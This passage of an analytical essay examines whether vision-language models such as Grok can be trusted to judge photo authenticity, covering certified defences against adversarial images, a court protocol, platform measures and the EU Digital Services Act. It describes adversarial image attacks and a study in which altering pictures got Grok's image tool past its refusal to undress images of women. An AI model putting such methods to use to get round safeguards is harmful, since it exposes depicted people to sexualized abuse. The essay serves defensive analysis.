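Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025) adapted the method to VLMs in *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*. A VLM can word the same answer in many ways, which makes votes hard to count, so they used a second language model to group answers with the same meaning. Using 100 noisy copies gave about half the radius of using 10,000. On four data-center GPUs, 100 copies took 2.8 seconds and 1,000 took 38 seconds, which is easily fast enough for a court. But the average radius was similar to those for ordinary image classifiers, so the method now needs less computation but still doesn't cover much larger changes.

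Xia and colleagues certified the embedding rather than the whole VLM's answers, which they considered too difficult and computationally demanding to certify. With σ = 0.5, they could guarantee that the embedding's similarity to the original stayed at 0.5 or above for changes up to a certain length, called the radius, which averaged 0.36 to 0.51 depending on the encoder. The average radius was 0.82 to 1.14 for sorting pictures into 50 kinds of object, but at most 0.16 for matching pictures with captions, which is closer to a fact-check.

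Their defence did much better in practice than it was guaranteed to. With only eight noisy copies per picture, it cut the attack's success rate against LLaVA from 93% to 3%, even though the attackers had full access to the protected encoder. LLaVA described 63% of the attacked pictures correctly, and the defence didn't reduce its accuracy on unaltered ones. A stronger attack aimed directly at the embedding was harder to stop. When the change had a length of 8, only 5.4% of the embeddings from the protected CLIP encoder stayed close to the originals.

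*Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest certified radius in these studies, an average of about 4 for images, using a VLM safety filter that flags unsafe combinations of pictures and text. Certifying one image took about 156 seconds on an H100, a high-end AI chip. But the filter called an input unsafe if a noisy copy had more than roughly a 1 in 22,000 chance of being labelled unsafe. Many false alarms might be acceptable in a safety filter, but a fact-checker with the same rule would probably call almost every photograph fake.

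### How defences have fared against attackers who knew of them

Zhang and colleagues recount a long record of defences that looked strong until someone studied how they worked. In 2017, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner got past ten methods for detecting altered images. A year later, Anish Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences from a leading machine learning conference. Seven hid the information an attacker uses to work out which pixel changes will help, but left the underlying weakness in place. The researchers got around these defences, for example by replacing a hidden step with an approximation. In 2020, Florian Tramèr and colleagues broke all thirteen newer defences they tested. Tramèr also co-wrote the study of the historical photographs, which is pessimistic about technical fixes.

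Work from 2025 and 2026 has produced defences for vision-language models that take less compute and don't require retraining the model, but testing has improved less. *Beyond False Stability* (2026) describes a common procedure in which researchers design an attack against the unprotected model and switch on the defence only afterward, which assumes that attackers don't know about the defence. Some defences fail even this easy test. *ReACT-CLIP* (2026) reports that one earlier method's accuracy fell to single digits at a perturbation size of 4/255 and to nearly zero at 16/255.

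Chen and colleagues and Xia and colleagues tested their defences against attackers with inside knowledge, and both defences kept some of their benefit. This is progress, but both teams evaluated their own methods, on open models much smaller than the leading commercial ones. A court should want an independent tester to repeat the tests on the model used in the case.

### A protocol for court

A court has an advantage that a public chatbot lacks. The attacker has to finish the altered picture before anyone files it, so the court can choose the models and settings afterward. Chen and colleagues found that attacks computed for one shift generally lost strength when the model received a different one. A judge could require these steps in this order:

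1. The party files the original image, or the earliest surviving copy, with its hash and custody record.
2. Both sides agree on the exact questions and on which answers will count as "genuine", "fake" or "can't tell".
3. A neutral expert picks several models from a list and draws random shifts and blurs.
4. The expert asks each model, from a new account, to describe the image and then give a verdict. She repeats this on the original and on the shifted copies, and saves the model versions, settings, prompts and full answers.
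5. She runs the same questions on genuine and edited photographs from the same kind of phone.
6. Outside testers who know the whole procedure try to fool it, and report how many attempts they needed.
7. The opponent gets all the files and records, and enough access to run his own tests before trial.
8. A human image examiner studies the file before seeing any model's answer, and testifies.

Several of these steps match the considerations in the note to draft Rule 707. Choosing the settings at random and having outsiders attack the procedure go beyond those considerations.

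Repeated runs on the same file test only whether the model is consistent. Running it on slightly shifted copies is more informative. If a verdict changes when the picture moves by three pixels, it probably depends on fine detail, and the expert should find out why. An unchanged verdict is weaker evidence, since an attacker may have designed the alteration to survive shifts.

The control photographs show how the model behaves on pictures like the one in dispute. The test needs many of them, because even if the model called none of 50 genuine photographs fake, its true false-alarm rate could still be nearly 6%.

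Anyone with access to a checking model, including the opponent, can practice on it and learn to fool it. Within one case, hashing the file before disclosing the models mostly solves this, because no one can replace the file afterward. Over many cases, people will learn which models are on the list, so the list has to change, and each change requires new tests.

These safeguards would cost far more than most traffic cases could justify. They work best when the bystander still has her phone, but then the court hardly needs a VLM. The AI reading would add most when there is no witness and no original, and in that case the protocol's first step can't rule out an earlier alteration.

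### What changes on a social platform

On X, Grok can answer without any of these steps. The person asking doesn't have to show where the picture came from or that the model is reliable. Nobody has to tell the photographer that Grok will assess her photograph, and no opposing party automatically receives the file, the settings or the earlier answers. A judge can keep a bad reading from the jury, but on X other users may read the answer before anyone checks it. An attacker can also ask the question from a second account, and so control both the picture and the wording of the question.

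A platform has evidence of an attacker's failed attempts, which a court usually lacks. Someone who tests 20 versions of a photograph on Grok from a private account sends 20 nearly identical pictures through the company's systems, and the company could look for such clusters. An attacker could avoid detection by testing on another company's model, since the same alteration often fools several models.

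Platforms' existing safeguards mostly address other problems, and some rely on an AI's reading of the image, which subtle alterations can also fool. After Grok produced large numbers of sexualized images of women in late 2025, X tightened its rules for editing pictures of women. Zhang and colleagues found that Grok's image tool refused every request to remove the clothing from unaltered AI-generated pictures of women. When they altered the pictures so that an AI would read them as showing men, the tool accepted 81% of the requests.

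The study suggests, but doesn't test, three measures for platforms: limiting the reach of VLM answers, labeling them as possibly manipulated, and spreading retractions of false ones.

A platform could show an answer only to the person who asked. This would slow the spread of false verdicts, but it would also slow correct ones, and Renault and colleagues found that AI fact-checks improved people's beliefs about as much as professional ones had. Users could also get around the limit with screenshots. A narrower rule might do less harm. Grok could still describe a news photograph publicly but decline to rule on its authenticity unless it can link to a published original.

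Labels are easy to add, but readers soon learn nothing from a warning that appears on every answer. Showing warnings only on suspicious answers requires a good detector. Suppose Grok gets 15,000 questions about whether pictures are genuine, and 15 of the pictures are attacks. A detector that catches 90% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of the other pictures would produce about 160 warnings, of which only 13 or 14 would be right. The rest would cast doubt on answers about pictures that nobody had attacked. Vague warnings could even backfire, as a model's unsure answers about false headlines did.

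Retractions interfere least with correct answers, and the platform can send them to everyone who saw the original reply. But somebody has to discover the mistake first, which is difficult when the picture looks normal. A retraction also won't reach people who saw the claim elsewhere, such as in the replies to Bernie Sanders where users copied Grok's false answer. And a retraction has to change what the model says next. Grok's admission about the photograph of Mariam Dawwas didn't change its later answers.

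Retractions seem the most worthwhile of the three, provided the platform keeps the picture's hash and blocks the same wrong answer from reappearing. The platform would also have to recognize near copies, because their hashes differ.

### What the Digital Services Act requires

The European Union's Digital Services Act comes close to requiring platforms to deal with such attacks. Its strictest rules apply to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, including X. These platforms must assess every year how their services and algorithms could harm things like public debate and elections, and take reasonable steps to reduce the risks. The assessment must consider deliberate manipulation of the service, which seems broad enough to cover someone fooling Grok with altered pictures, but the act sets no accuracy standard for a chatbot's answers.

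The act lists labels for deepfakes among the possible steps. A genuine photograph with slightly altered pixels probably wouldn't count as a deepfake, because what it shows is true.

Users get something like notice when a platform acts against their posts. If X removes or demotes a photograph for breaking its rules, it has to tell the person who posted it why, and she can complain. A false reply from Grok under her photograph doesn't trigger that duty, because the photograph stays up.

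Outside scrutiny comes from yearly independent audits and from researchers, who can request certain data from the largest platforms and could use it to measure how often a chatbot misreads pictures. In December 2025, the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for failing to give researchers the access to public data that the act requires.
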